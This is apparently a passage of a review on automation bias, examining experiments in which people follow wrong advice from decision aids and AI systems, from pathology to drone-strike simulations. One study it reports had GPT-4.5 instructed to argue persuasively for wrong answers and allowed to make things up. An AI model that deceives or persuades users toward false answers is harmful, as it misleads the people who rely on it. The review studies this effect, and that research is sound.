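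In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts gave up their own earlier assessment for the system's. This improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues cite those 38 cases, about 7% of the 560 estimates, as examples of strong automation bias.

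That classification relies on hindsight. The experts could not know in advance which of the 67 changes would help, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance. Judging whether they deferred too readily also requires knowing how often they were right when they disagreed with the system and kept their own assessment.

A reviewer of the article similarly objected that the experts may have lacked confidence in their own assessments and trusted the system for good reason. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on how the system performs, not on how confident the user feels. This is true, but a user with perfectly calibrated trust in a 90% reliable aid will still sometimes follow its wrong advice. A user's confidence is also relevant evidence if she tends to be right when she feels sure.

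Their own example of a loan officer is a better case. He knows that a credit-scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, whose income is often irregular. He thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. The system labels her high-risk, and he accepts the label because the system has usually been right. He has ignored a specific reason to doubt this output, and his reasoning would be just as poor if she later defaulted.

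People may also follow an aid against their own view for reasons unrelated to trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour reliably but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues do not class this as automation bias, although the resulting decisions might look the same.

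### Wrong advice from a language model

In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o, and were free to ignore the recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

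Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed recommendations affected only the three cases they concerned, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors had caused automation bias.

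Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would mislead physicians. If a senior colleague or a textbook had given the same wrong advice, scores might have fallen just as far. On this view, the trial shows that bad information harms diagnosis but does not isolate an effect of automation. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, researchers should ask whether physicians reason better with AI than without it.

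One argument for the trial's conclusion is that the usual definitions of automation bias do not require an aid to be more misleading than a person. A physician who accepts a language model's wrong diagnosis even though the case notes contradict it has made a commission error, even if she would have believed a colleague too. A familiar psychological cause does not make the mistake less harmful to the patient. The physicians in the trial also had training, other resources and permission to ignore the advice, which should have helped them resist it.

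*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) cannot show how much of the loss in scores came from commission errors. According to the trial's registered plan, both groups received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, three of which were flawed for one group, and the researchers would treat a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias. But some gap could arise even if nobody followed a flawed recommendation. Suppose physicians score 75% without advice and 85% with good advice. Those who ignored the three flawed recommendations would score 75% on those cases and 85% on the others, for an average of 80%. They would trail the other group by five points only because they had received less help.

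Several further conditions would separate the explanations:

| Added condition | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| No advice | Whether flawed advice is worse than none, or physicians merely lose the benefit of good advice |
| The same right and wrong advice, attributed to a human specialist | Whether advice misleads more when it comes from AI |
| The same AI advice, after physicians record their own diagnosis | How much of the effect is anchoring, and how often physicians abandon a correct diagnosis |

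The comparison with a human specialist bears most directly on the objection. If wrong advice lowered physicians' scores on the affected cases by 28 points whether it came from AI or a specialist, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that automation added nothing. If the specialist's errors lowered scores by only 15 points, the source would matter. Both sources would need to give correct advice on other cases, so that physicians had the same reason to listen to each. Researchers would also have to record whether physicians returned to the case notes, because they cannot distinguish weak from strong automation bias by scores alone.

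A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, compared AI-labelled and expert-labelled advice in an economic game. Participants used a partner's record to judge whether the partner would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so with AI-labelled advice to cooperate. Expert-labelled advice had no significant effect. The label can therefore strongly affect whether people follow advice, though they may respond differently when diagnosing patients than in a game.

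Language models may also be unusually persuasive, since their fluent, assured wording could convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions this concern but found no studies that tested it directly.

### Skipping a check on purpose

The radiologist in the cost model who accepts every draft from a 90% reliable program knows that one in ten is wrong, but she skips the checks because they would take more time than they save her. Each wrong draft she signs looks like a commission error, since she had the scan and could have seen that the draft was wrong. Whether she is biased depends partly on what "bias" means. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical accounts. In one, a bias is a shortcut for coping with uncertainty and need not be a fault, so she could be both biased and sensible. In the other,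 a bias is a systematic departure from a standard the person ought to meet, so she is biased only if skipping the check breaches such a standard.

Varying the effort a check takes and the harm an error causes can help researchers distinguish people who skip checks to save effort from people who have stopped paying attention. Those saving effort should check more when checks become easier or errors more harmful, whereas those who have stopped paying attention may not. The students in the first life-support experiment behaved partly as if they were saving effort. They opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, which took more work to check. Over time they also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as an improvement in efficiency.

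A person's beliefs are also relevant. The students in the flight simulation thought that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, and the gauges and map were on the same screen. Ignoring the gauges and map made sense only if errors hardly mattered to the students or if looking away from the moving target was a serious disadvantage. Errors may have mattered little to them, because they took part for course credit. Paying them substantially for correct responses would have tested this. If they had still followed wrong instructions, saving effort would have been a less plausible explanation.

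Users may also break their own rules. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. However, they may have given the textbook answer on the questionnaire and judged differently under pressure.

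The four students who opened all the readings but could not report them correctly are the hardest to describe as saving effort, because they had taken the time to check and gained nothing from it. Easier checks might persuade someone who was saving effort to look more often, but would not necessarily help people like these students. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly say that the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and lead organisations to choose ineffective remedies. They note that organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

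Someone who knowingly checks less to save time or effort can still be at fault. The radiologist may correctly judge the program's reliability and the consequences for herself and still be negligent toward the patient, who bears part of the harm from an error. If the hospital had left her no time for the checks, much of the blame would be the hospital's.

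## How heavy workload changes dependence on an aid

People often explain unchecked output by saying the user was too busy to check it. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that may contribute to automation bias. Some researchers suggest that overloaded people follow an aid even when they doubt it. If so, a heavy workload would be especially risky for people who partly trust an aid, because it would remove the checks that normally protect them from its errors.

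### From partial trust to unchecked output

The full claim is a causal chain with four links:

- Partial trust makes people check the aid's output.
- Checking adds to their workload.
- A heavy workload makes them check less and follow the aid more.
- They then miss some of the aid's errors, so their trust does not fall.

People with a heavy workload may check the aid less without stopping altogether. Checking less leaves a person with less to do, which frees some time for checking, so she might settle at a moderate amount. She could also respond by ignoring the aid and working unaided, rather than following it unchecked.

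The example of the radiologist's draft reports shows why following the aid may be more attractive under a heavy workload. Suppose that on a very busy night each minute is worth twice as much to her as a minute the following week, when she would deal with the consequences of an error. If she thinks a draft has a 60% chance of being right, accepting it still takes an average of 12 minutes of her time the following week. But checking it that night counts as 16 minutes instead of 8, and writing the report herself counts as 20 instead of 10. She should therefore accept a draft that she would have checked on a quiet day, although she trusts the program just as much. Checking is no longer the best option at any level of trust. She should accept a draft if she thinks the chance that it is right is above one third, and otherwise write her own.

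Researchers have mostly tested the links one at a time. Patton found an average correlation of -0.31 between people's trust in automation and how much they looked at it, so more trusting people tended to monitor less. This supports the idea that doubt prompts checking. However, the average comes from only three correlations, two from one study of 35 people and the third from six people. As for the effort of checking, Stasch and Mack's participants had to keep watching a half-reliable tracking system and reported as much workload as they did without it. The effect of load on checking has received more attention. The last link is the least tested, because researchers would have to record load, trust and which errors people noticed over many cases.

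### Checking while doing other tasks

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported that people who supervised an automated system in a flight simulation missed many of its failures when they also had other tasks, but few when supervision was their only task. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* applies the same idea to medicine, describing users as least likely to catch an imperfect aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

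The 1993 result fits the attention-based account of complacency, but it does not show that people neglected a system they only partly trusted. Participants missed the most failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, which may have led them to trust it more than that.

Eye-tracking studies come closer to separating attention from trust. Patton describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people under heavier load looked less at the automated task, but their trust and reliance did not change. In a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while a 70% reliable warning system helped them watch four gauges. When the target became harder to control, they looked at the gauges less but also trusted the warning system less.

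Both experiments suggest that load reduces checking, but their results differ on whether it also reduces trust. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, examined whether trust might fall because people who concentrate on another task see less of what the aid does and so have less evidence that it works. They asked 20 people to put the joystick task first and another 20 to accept a lower standard on it. They expected heavy load to reduce trust in the first group, but it reduced ratings of the aid's performance only in the second, which counts against this explanation.

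Sato's group also tested the effect of risk, in an experiment published in 2020. They told some participants that poor performance would mean repeating the whole experiment. Trust was similar under light and heavy load, but under heavy load, people who faced this penalty trusted the aid more than those who didn't. Sato and colleagues later summarised the experiment differently, as showing that heavy load lowers trust only when people perceive high risk. An extra session is a mild penalty compared with harming a patient, so the experiment is weak evidence about dangerous work.

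### Following a system they doubted

Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) ran the experiment that best matches the claim. They found that people under heavy load kept relying on a system even though they trusted it less, according to *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* by Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues (2019). Daly's master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), appears to describe the same experiment, and Biros chaired the thesis committee.

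Forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets directed simulated aircraft against an attacking force. An automated system recommended moves, which they could accept with a click, several at a time. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse. Before the test, half of the participants read that an enemy attack had temporarily disabled the system and that its recommendations were now in question. The heavy-load version had about two and a half times as many aircraft as the lighter one.

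| Group | Trust afterwards (scale of 1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt, light load | 4.72 | 82% |
| No doubt, heavy load | 4.90 | 84% |
| Doubt, light load | 3.54 | 42% |
| Doubt, heavy load | 3.38 | 62% |

Among people with doubts, those under heavy load accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations than those who weren't, although their trust was no higher. Among people without doubts, load made almost no difference. Both groups with doubts had trust levels close to the middle of the scale, so the result is roughly what the chain predicts for partial trust.

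However, each group had only ten people. Daly compared the groups in pairs and found a significant difference between the two groups with doubts. A direct test of the stronger claim, that load matters more when people have doubts, narrowly misses significance when calculated from his published averages (p ≈ 0.055).

Daly also measured how many recommendations people accepted, but not whether they examined them first or how many wrong ones they followed. Because people had far more aircraft to direct and the manual alternative was slow, accepting doubtful recommendations may have been their best option. The experiment therefore shows that people depended more on the aid under heavy load without trusting it more, but it does not show that load caused automation bias.

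### Time pressure and wrong advice in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, also tested whether time pressure makes experts more likely to give up a correct judgement. Each expert estimated the tumour-cell percentage in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The real AI system used in the experiment did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

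Experts gave up a correct assessment for the system's wrong one in 38 cases, about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. Of these, 19 occurred under time pressure and 19 without it. But the average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

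The conclusion about severity is uncertain because the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases on each side. The 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report only descriptive statistics for these cases because there were so few. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without advice, since people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice. A group that made both estimates without advice would have shown how often this happens. However, the 7% rate includes images on which the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone, so experts must have given up correct judgements more than 7% of the time when it was wrong.

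There is firmer evidence that time pressure made experts follow the system more closely. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their own initial estimate toward the system's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the system's was 40%, this would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. Even if the two estimates were 100 points apart, the increase would add only 6 points to the error. It therefore cannot fully explain the 8.4-point difference in severity, unless experts shifted much more in those cases. A step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, reduced the shift toward the system's estimate by about as much as time pressure increased it.

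The AI system also helped hurried experts on average. Time pressure raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the system, so following it more closely was not generally a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-second countdown differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of cases.

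### Verification complexity

In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people had a single task, although many researchers had believed it occurred only when people had several. It typically occurred in single tasks when people had to make a diagnosis and the aid's output was hard to verify, a difficulty Lyell and Coiera call verification complexity. A pilot can verify an engine warning by looking at one gauge, but a doctor verifying a drug alert may have to compare the drug with the patient's illnesses, allergies, test results and other medicines.

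The complexity of checking an aid's advice could explain findings about both multiple tasks and single complex tasks. Several easy checks may together demand as much as one difficult check, so a person with many tasks and a person with one complex task could reach the same limit. Complexity describes the structure of a check rather than the time it takes, so the same complex check may take an expert two minutes and a student ten.

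Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how workload affects dependence on an aid with 120 medical students in their last two years. The students prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list included one drug that would be dangerous. In some cases a program gave correct alerts, in others it gave none, and in the rest it missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them in a built-in drug reference. In effect, the students were told to trust the program partly.

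Simple cases contained six pieces of information and complex ones seventeen. If any two pieces might conflict, a simple case has 15 possible pairs and a complex one has 136. Some simple cases also included an interruption in which students had to calculate a dose before continuing.

| Error | Simple | Simple with interruption | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, no program | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
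| Prescribed the dangerous drug, program failed to flag it | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe drug, no program | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Left out the safe drug, program warned against it | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts and missing alerts greatly increased errors, but neither complexity nor interruptions made this effect significantly larger. This seems to contradict the idea that load leads to automation bias, though the result might have been different if students had faced a deadline. They could spend longer on complex cases and did, with a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones. There was also limited room for an increase, because about three quarters of students missed the dangerous drug even in simple cases when the program failed to flag it.

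*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that students were just as likely to open the crucial drug reference entry in complex cases as in simple ones. But among those who used the reference, the share of time spent reading it fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. Combined with the median times, this suggests roughly 18 seconds of reading per drug in simple cases and 8 seconds in complex ones. Less reading was associated with more errors, but 46% of those who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert still followed the alert, much like the engineering students who looked at information without taking it in.

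In the Lyell team's analysis, students who prescribed the dangerous drug reported lower mental load than those who avoided it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if heavy load made people depend more on an aid. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a similar result from Ong and colleagues, whose clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. The clinicians rated their mental burden as lower with AI, even in cases where a correct answer became incorrect.

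These findings do not rule out load as a cause of errors. Someone who feels overloaded may stop checking and then feel less loaded, so people who erred because of load would report low load afterwards. Alternatively, people who made errors may not have noticed that the case was difficult. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying load and measuring it both before and after the decision.

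### When load reduces dependence

A heavier workload sometimes increases people's dependence on an aid and sometimes reduces it. Patton cites four studies in which dependence rose as tasks became harder and two in which it fell. Rosbach and colleagues found similarly mixed results for time pressure, which increased dependence in a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues but reduced it in a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey.

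One possible reason is that using an aid also takes time. If the radiologist has to open a separate window to see the program's results, she may skip them when she is in a hurry and judge the scan herself. If the program has already drawn circles on the scan, she would save little time by ignoring them. Researchers could test this by giving people the same advice either automatically or on request.

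The effect of workload may also depend on which task becomes harder. In Daly's experiment, the additional aircraft made the aided task harder to do by hand, so the aid became more useful. In Karpinsky's, another task became harder and drew attention away from the aid and the gauges. Two experiments with robots show a similar contrast, although they measured trust instead of dependence. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 54 people took turns with an automated robot arm to build a pyramid of blocks. In the harder versions, they could see the blocks only through cameras, which made it difficult to control the arm themselves. They trusted the robot more under heavy load, possibly because they had become less confident in their own control.

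Ahmad and colleagues found that people whose pupil measurements indicated a higher mental workload during a memory game trusted their robot partner less. But they measured workload without directly varying it, and the robot gave wrong help either 3% or 50% of the time. A robot that is often wrong could both make the game harder and reduce trust, even if workload has no effect on trust.

Where the difficulty lies can't explain everything, since Lyell and colleagues made the aided task more complex and found no increase in automation bias. People may also respond differently to an aid that is always on than to one they can switch off. Patton notes that people usually depend more on always-on aids as difficulty rises, but that difficulty had little effect on use in the few older studies of aids people could switch on and off. Deciding whether to switch takes effort, and an overloaded person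 may leave the aid as it is.

Patton's experiments suggest that people have to notice a task's difficulty before it affects whether they use an aid. In a simulated warehouse, people did not use the aid more in the harder version, but they were also just as confident in their own ability as in the easier one. In a task where people identified hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. A third experiment found that use depended on how much workload people felt they had and on the gap between their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves. The US Army aviators were similarly more likely to accept prompts to switch on automation when their workload was high. Someone who trusts an aid only moderately may therefore depend on it heavily when she has even less confidence in herself.

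A single measure of dependence can hide changes in opposite directions. In a 2019 study by Chien and colleagues, which Patton reviews, people complied more with alerts under heavy workload but relied more on the absence of alerts under light workload.

### Predicting behaviour from reported trust

If load can change dependence without changing trust, trust ratings should predict dependence poorly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation. In an earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, the average was 0.15 and individual results ranged from -0.23 to 0.71, with the highest coming from only six people. A correlation of 0.15 means differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence.

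Suppose a hospital asks two radiologists how much they trust the same program. If trust and dependence both follow a bell curve, the one who reports more trust will also depend on the program more about 55% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Trust predicts monitoring a little better. With a correlation of -0.31 between them, the more trusting radiologist would monitor the program less about 60% of the time.

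Changing someone's trust in an aid may still change how much they use it, even if trust and use are only weakly correlated between people. Daly found a correlation of 0.68 between trust and use, but he pooled people who had read the warning with people who had not. The warning lowered both trust and use, which would produce a high correlation even if the more trusting people within each group accepted no more recommendations than the others. Patton and Wickens likewise found that both trust and dependence rose when experimenters made automation more reliable, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. Someone using a trust survey might therefore correctly predict that an improved program will get more use, but overestimate the increase.

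The role of workload is less clear. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and either dependence or monitoring: those by Chien, Zhang and Yang, and Karpinsky. Their results conflict, and none reported how the correlation changed with workload. It would presumably weaken if overloaded people have to use the aid whatever they think of it. Chancey and Handley's *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that trust influences dependence only if people have a clear choice and depending on the aid involves some risk. A radiologist with forty scans left and no time to read them unaided faces plenty of risk but has hardly any choice. The length of her queue would probably predict how many drafts she will sign unread better than her trust rating would.

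## Experiments on over-reliance on AI advice

Trust ratings predict dependence poorly, so researchers who study over-reliance mostly look at the answers people give. This requires cases with a known right answer, including some where the AI is wrong. Most recent experiments use language models or advice labeled as coming from an AI.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

The most informative design records each person's answer before and after they see the AI's advice. Over-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first switches to the AI's wrong answer. Under-reliance is the share in which a person who was wrong at first keeps their answer even though the AI is right. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start count toward neither measure.

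Suppose the radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about 100 scans, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Her correct answers are as follows:

| Scans | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on which the AI is right | 60 | 65 |
| 20 on which the AI is wrong | 10 | 5 |
| All 100 | 70 | 70 |

She now catches 5 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10, but a hospital that looked only at the total would conclude that the AI had made no difference. If she changed her answers only to match the AI's, she both over-relied on it, in 5 of the 10 cases where she had been right and the AI wrong, and under-relied on it, in 15 of the 20 cases where she had been wrong and the AI right.

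Her agreement with the AI would not show this. It rises from 70 scans to 80, made up of 65 where the AI is right and 15 where it is wrong. A colleague who started with the same answers might also agree with the AI on 80 scans by accepting ten good corrections and no bad ones. The colleague would then have 80 correct answers, while the radiologist would have 70. Agreement also includes every case in which a person would have reached the AI's answer without help.

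However, a person can catch few of an AI's errors and still get good results. If the radiologist accepted all of the AI's advice, she would catch none of its errors but would be right on 80 scans, more than she gets right now, with or without advice. Her ability to catch errors matters most if the hospital employs her as a safeguard, or if the AI's errors do more harm than her own.

Asking people to write down an answer before they see the AI's advice may make them less willing to follow it, so the measurement can reduce the over-reliance it is meant to detect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't, but then they can't see who changed their mind.

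Open-ended tasks have no single right answer to score, so in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) removed a key step from plans written by ChatGPT. Participants could use these plans as advice when planning events such as a camping trip. Those who did wrote more detailed plans but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. A second experiment assigned the advice at random and found that seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves.

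### Steady accuracy, fewer errors caught

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a pattern much like the radiologist's. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. Some questions asked whether a language model was being deceptive or a robot's plan was unsafe, and others tested facts or reasoning.

Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's. In one condition they worked unaided. In another they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short reason. In the third, Google's model Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from other figures that Shi and colleagues report.

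| Aid | Questions | Correct unaided | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| | Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| | Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, the groups lost about 220 correct answers on questions Sonnet got wrong, where they could have corrected it, and gained about 190 on questions it got right. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided groups would be right on 78% of questions, compared with about 72% when choosing between Sonnet and the aided groups. In practice, Shi and colleagues found no method of choosing between human and AI answers that consistently beat the better of the two.

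The candidates appeared in random order and without Sonnet's ranking, so people were not simply deferring to its favourite answer. Yet when the favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Picking at random would have done better. Either Sonnet's reasons were convincing or people also found the wrong answer natural. With Gemini, people often had little to do except review. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had filled in 96% of the parts.

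It is unclear from the records whether Shi and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On unsafe robot plans, accuracy was 89.7% unaided, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini, but only 11 people answered the robot questions unaided.

The researchers scored Sonnet and Gemini on answers generated separately from the advice people saw. For two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they were scored but not when they advised people. On one of these sets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 percentage points, or about 79 of 300 questions, which is more than the net loss across all the datasets. Unaided people may have looked up the answers, though nobody recorded whether they did. If the suggestions led people to stop searching, much of the loss came from neglecting other evidence, which is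 automation bias in the usual sense.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most experiments require people to choose an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. In five online experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun, almost always got wrong.

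In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

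| Experiment | Result | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| | Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, with payment reminders | Declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| | Correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, AI answer always shown | Declined | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| | Correct | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

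Across these experiments, people without payment answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI. Using AI thus reduced their correct answers by about two thirds. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

Payment helped a little. In the fourth experiment, paid people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid people, and were right more often. But they still did badly financially. On that experiment's average results, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this.

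The researchers argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was almost always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People who had used such models might reasonably expect an AI to know about films. Without payment, they also lost nothing by guessing. The experiments show that people readily follow AI where it is wrong, but they don't show that people trust it more than its usual accuracy warrants.

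The fall in correct answers is harder to defend, because some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. But the researchers did not record whether anyone looked the film up. People who didn't could check the AI's answer only against their memories, and a vague memory of a uniform is much weaker evidence than a gauge on the same screen.

### An assistant that is always wrong

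People might learn to distrust a bad assistant after using it for a while. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

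The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the first two experiments, another group had an adviser that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

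| Experiment | Student's own answer to the fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers adjusted their trust, though not fully. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can do the opposite of what it says. After the adviser had failed four times in a row, 61% of the unsure students still took its advice. Given how unsure they had been, Jones and colleagues would have expected about 40% of all the unsure students to switch by chance.

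Students who never learned the right answers showed no clear sign of adjusting, since the difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. The way the researchers chose the first four questions helps explain this. Each student had confidently answered two of them correctly and two wrongly, so an adviser that was always right agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, and so did one that was always wrong. To tell the two apart, students would have had to judge the quality of the arguments.

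Some participants may have noticed the adviser's errors without acting on what they noticed. In the second experiment, students rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the reliable adviser an average of 3.0 and the unreliable one 4.0, yet they followed both equally often. This matters for ordinary use because people often consult AI about things they can't check.

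The third experiment also compared conversations with bare messages that gave only the adviser's answer. Students switched in 42% of conversations and after 17% of bare messages. Much of the over-reliance in these experiments therefore came from persuasion. A user who skips the check to save time would presumably accept a bare answer too. Students who reach the wrong answer through conversation do make an effort, but they put it into following the adviser's reasoning.

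### AI advice compared with human advice

Persuasive human advisers mislead people too. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the AI with another participant for some people. Participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also increased trust in the AI more than in the human. But a language model can write fluent explanations faster than most students can type, so better arguments may explain part of the gap.

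Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, removed this difference by changing only the supposed source of the advice. They asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces, half real and half AI-generated, was real. Each face came with guidance said to come from either people or AI. The guidance was right only half the time, so it carried no information.

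Among people given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, whereas general trust in humans made no difference among people given human guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to create bias. Their evidence is indirect, because the two groups completed different questionnaires and a general attitude to AI is not the same as trust in one piece of guidance. People who like AI may also differ in other ways that affect how well they judge faces.

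In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) had earlier shown that people follow AI-labelled advice even when it contradicts both the available information and their own assessment. Participants in their economic game had an incentive to decide well, but following the advice often led to worse outcomes for them and had undesirable effects on third parties. The game is a better test of automation bias than the film questions because it gave people specific evidence to weigh against the advice.

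UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports on simulated decisions about drone strikes. To make the simulation feel serious, researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike leaves behind. Participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their final choices, after unreliable advice from a robot, were right only about 50% of the time. In interviews and surveys, they indicated that they had taken the decisions seriously, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation, although they knew that nobody could actually die.

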